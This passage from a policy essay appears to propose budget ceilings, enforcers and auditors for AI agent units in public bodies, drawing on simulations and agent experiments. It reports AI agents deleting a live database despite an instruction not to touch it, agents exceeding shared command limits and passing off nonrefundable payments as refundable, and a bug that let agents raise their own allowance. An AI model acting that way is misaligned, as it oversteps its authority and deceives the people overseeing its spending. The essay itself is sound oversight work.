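An AI agent has no career, savings or liberty to lose. Ciliberto and colleagues note that giving an agent legal duties would not by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them. *Agent Contracts* therefore halts an agent instead of punishing it, and attributes responsibility to whoever divided up the budget. An agent still needs computing power to pursue any goal, which gives some leverage over it. *How to Count AIs* argues that this holds even if agents do not fear sanctions.

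The Antideficiency Act's penalties can deter only the people around the unit. OMB (2025) requires an agency's controls to let its head identify the person responsible for any overrun, and an AI unit should have a named person responsible for overruns from the start. But an agency could easily name someone who could not have prevented the overrun. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) repeats the researcher Elish's warning against using human overseers as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they could not control.

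The named person should therefore be able to see every commitment, divide the unit's money among its agents and stop the unit at any time. If the director overrules that person and raises the ceiling, the director should answer for the increase, as a British minister does after giving a written direction.

The enforcer should report to the director on the same day, without the operating team's clearance. The named person can add an explanation later. The reports should include refusals, which American agencies do not have to report. If the enforcer refuses 200 requests in an hour, the unit may be malfunctioning or looking for a gap in the rules, even though it hasn't overspent.

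### A limit on the whole group

An AI unit can grow much faster than an agency can hire staff, because it can start more copies of an agent whenever it has the computing power. If the limit applied to each agent, the total resources the unit could use would rise with the number of agents.

Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that was willing to risk $250,000. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had a limit on how often it could order. A price alert then made buying look sensible to all of them at once. Every order passed the individual checks, but the company's unrecoverable losses averaged 2.4 times what it had been willing to risk. With a thousand agents, they averaged 48 times that amount. A shared ledger that reserved the possible loss before each order kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. The simulation shows how this failure can happen,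 but it used invented prices and can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, found something similar in an experiment with real models. A planner, an executor and a verifier had a joint limit of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, using about three times the limit. When Heng showed them the running count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it, and their average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs with one model are a small sample, but they suggest that an AI unit needs more than the count the National Guard lacked, because agents may exceed a limit even when shown the correct total.

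Even when software enforces a limit, agents can exceed it because of timing. Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports, the most expensive of which cost one user about $2,150. One recurring fault occurs when an agent hands work to several others that share a budget, and each checks the balance before any of the others has recorded its spending. Khan reproduced the fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when the software made them update the balance one at a time.

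The limit should also cover work that an agent delegates. *Concordat* takes a new agent's allowance out of the allowance of the agent that created it, so creating more agents does not increase the total money available. *Agent libOS* charges each cost to the process that incurred it and to every process above it in the chain.

If only the group has a limit, one agent can use up the whole group's budget. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up the token budget of an entire course. In Mohammadi's simulation, giving a misbehaving group of agents its own smaller budget raised the share of work that a neighbouring group could complete from 48% to 89%. But too many small limits can block work that the total budget would cover. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a three-night hotel stay with a budget of €2,000. A cap of €600 a night would rule out one night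 at €900 and two at €500, although the total is only €1,900.

### Approval beforehand, and a block that works

American agencies took a median of four years to report a violation, while an AI unit that spends $2,000 an hour would use up its $30,000 in 15 hours. Mohammadi also tested a system that halted all the agents once their losses reached the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when the system received loss data immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 steps late in a 1,000-step simulation.

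*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggests that the occasional reviews public bodies use to approve systems will only partly suit AI agents. Software would have to approve routine commitments within seconds, and people would decide only the large or unusual ones. Later audits remain useful for limits that a unit can exceed only gradually. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) gives the example of a building run by agents. Software simulates each command before it takes effect to keep power demand below the building's limit, and auditors check carbon emissions against the meters afterwards.

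In one respect, an AI unit is easier to control than a federal official, who can sign a contract regardless of how much money is left. A unit with no bank details, cloud passwords or cards of its own cannot pay for anything until the enforcer supplies them. The enforcer can therefore prevent most overruns instead of punishing them.

But the block works only if it covers every way the unit can commit money. An agent might email a supplier and promise to pay, and the supplier might then have a claim against the Survey even though no money had moved. The Survey should tell its suppliers that an order is valid only with a reservation number from the enforcer, and should check the unit's outgoing messages.

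The blocking software can also have faults. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. It also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. The next version fixed both errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which presents a system with supposedly provable spending limits, reports a defect in its own enforcement that nobody could have detected from outside, because everything an operator could inspect looked correct. Its developers now recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code, since if none would, nobody has checked that the limit works.

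### Choosing the enforcer

An enforcer needs to be independent of the operating team, know about commitments before the unit makes them, and be able to stop them. None of the obvious candidates meets all three requirements by default.

| Candidate | Independence | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A separate company, but it earns more when the unit uses more | Use of its own models | Can refuse the next request |
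| Cloud host | The same conflict of interest | Servers and storage it rents to the unit | Can refuse new servers and shut down running ones |
| Bank or card issuer | Fairly independent, though it may earn fees on payments | Payments, but not unpaid orders | Can refuse payments, but not contracts |
| Auditor | Strong, if the funder appoints it | All the unit's records, if it has access | None, unless it controls the unit's credentials |
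| Regulator | Strong, but open to political pressure | Mostly what operators must report | Depends on the law, and usually slow |

The provider and the cloud host can act fastest, but each sees only part of the spending. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off a session that reaches its budget, but it cannot set separate limits for the agents within a session or enforce a total across several providers. A unit that reached its limit with one company could move to another.

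Banks and sellers have their own reasons to refuse bad transactions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that if an AI company's agents cause many returns and disputed charges, other businesses can refuse to deal with them. Refusing protects those businesses from bad purchases, but it does little to stop a unit that pays promptly but buys too much.

An auditor appointed by the funder and given control of the unit's credentials looks like the best choice for most units. It would see commitments to every supplier and have no reason to want the total to rise. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General is the nearest precedent, although he approves credits for the Treasury rather than individual contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could run the software that checks each action. The provider, host and bank would still set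 their own limits, which would catch some of the auditor's mistakes.

An auditor that approves commitments should not be the only one to examine them afterwards, because it would be checking its own work. A regulator could help by inspecting enforcers and setting standards for them, without having to approve anything in real time.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) divides similar duties for military AI agents. Each agent would have a limit on the irreversible harm it can do before a human must authorise more. Developers would build the accounting, procurement agencies would verify that nobody could bypass it, and regulators would set minimum standards. But the commanders who use the agents would also set each limit and authorise increases. That makes the limit close to an internal budget, and a commander in the middle of an operation will have strong reasons to agree to an increase.

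### Cost, delay, capture and cheap harm

If an auditor charged $20,000 a year to approve the unit's commitments, the fee would be a sixth of the unit's grant and probably more than its likely overruns would cost. An auditor that served many units with standard software could charge each of them much less. Small units that cannot do much damage may need only a prepaid balance. Writing the rules is also expensive, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix an agreement that has the wrong terms.

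The right size for the grant may be unclear. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, describes a discussion in which practitioners could not settle this for AI. Their invoices exceeded what they needed because some of the spending was wasted, but most teams could not measure the waste. A strict ceiling based on last year's invoices would therefore leave room for the same waste.

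Stalled work is a more serious drawback. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared ledger allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those after it. Once the agents had used up the budget, routine purchases also had to wait for the next period. Letting a human approve a limited number of exceptions brought routine purchasing back to 93% but added $75,000 of recorded risk. Doubling the budget would also have let more purchases through, but the agents then exceeded the company's actual tolerance in up to a third of runs. An attacker could also cause a stoppage by filling the ledger with reservations.

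Such delays are acceptable for the database move, which can wait until January, but not for flood forecasts. The Survey should fund the forecasts separately so that they don't compete with other work for money.

The auditor may also come to serve the unit it is supposed to limit. An auditor that the operating team can replace has a reason to approve doubtful requests, much as Italian auditors did when mayors chose them. The funder could assign auditors at random from a qualified list and change them every few years. Because the auditor controls the credentials, anyone who bribes or hacks it also gains access to the money of every unit it serves. Requiring a second approval for unusually large commitments would limit the damage.

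Even a perfect ceiling cannot prevent harmful actions that cost very little. *Bounded Loops* cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. Such a deletion can use almost no computing, so no plausible budget would have prevented it.

Spending conditions can prevent some harm of this kind, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes records. Mohammadi's proposal goes further by giving the agents a budget for irreversible loss and charging each action the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. These charges are hard to set. When they were half the correct amount, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, the agents could make only 5% of the proposed purchases, measured by value. When several agents passed off nonrefundable payments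 as refundable, they exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Because spending is much easier to measure than harm, a ceiling on resources will usually be more reliable than a ceiling on damage, even where the damage matters more.
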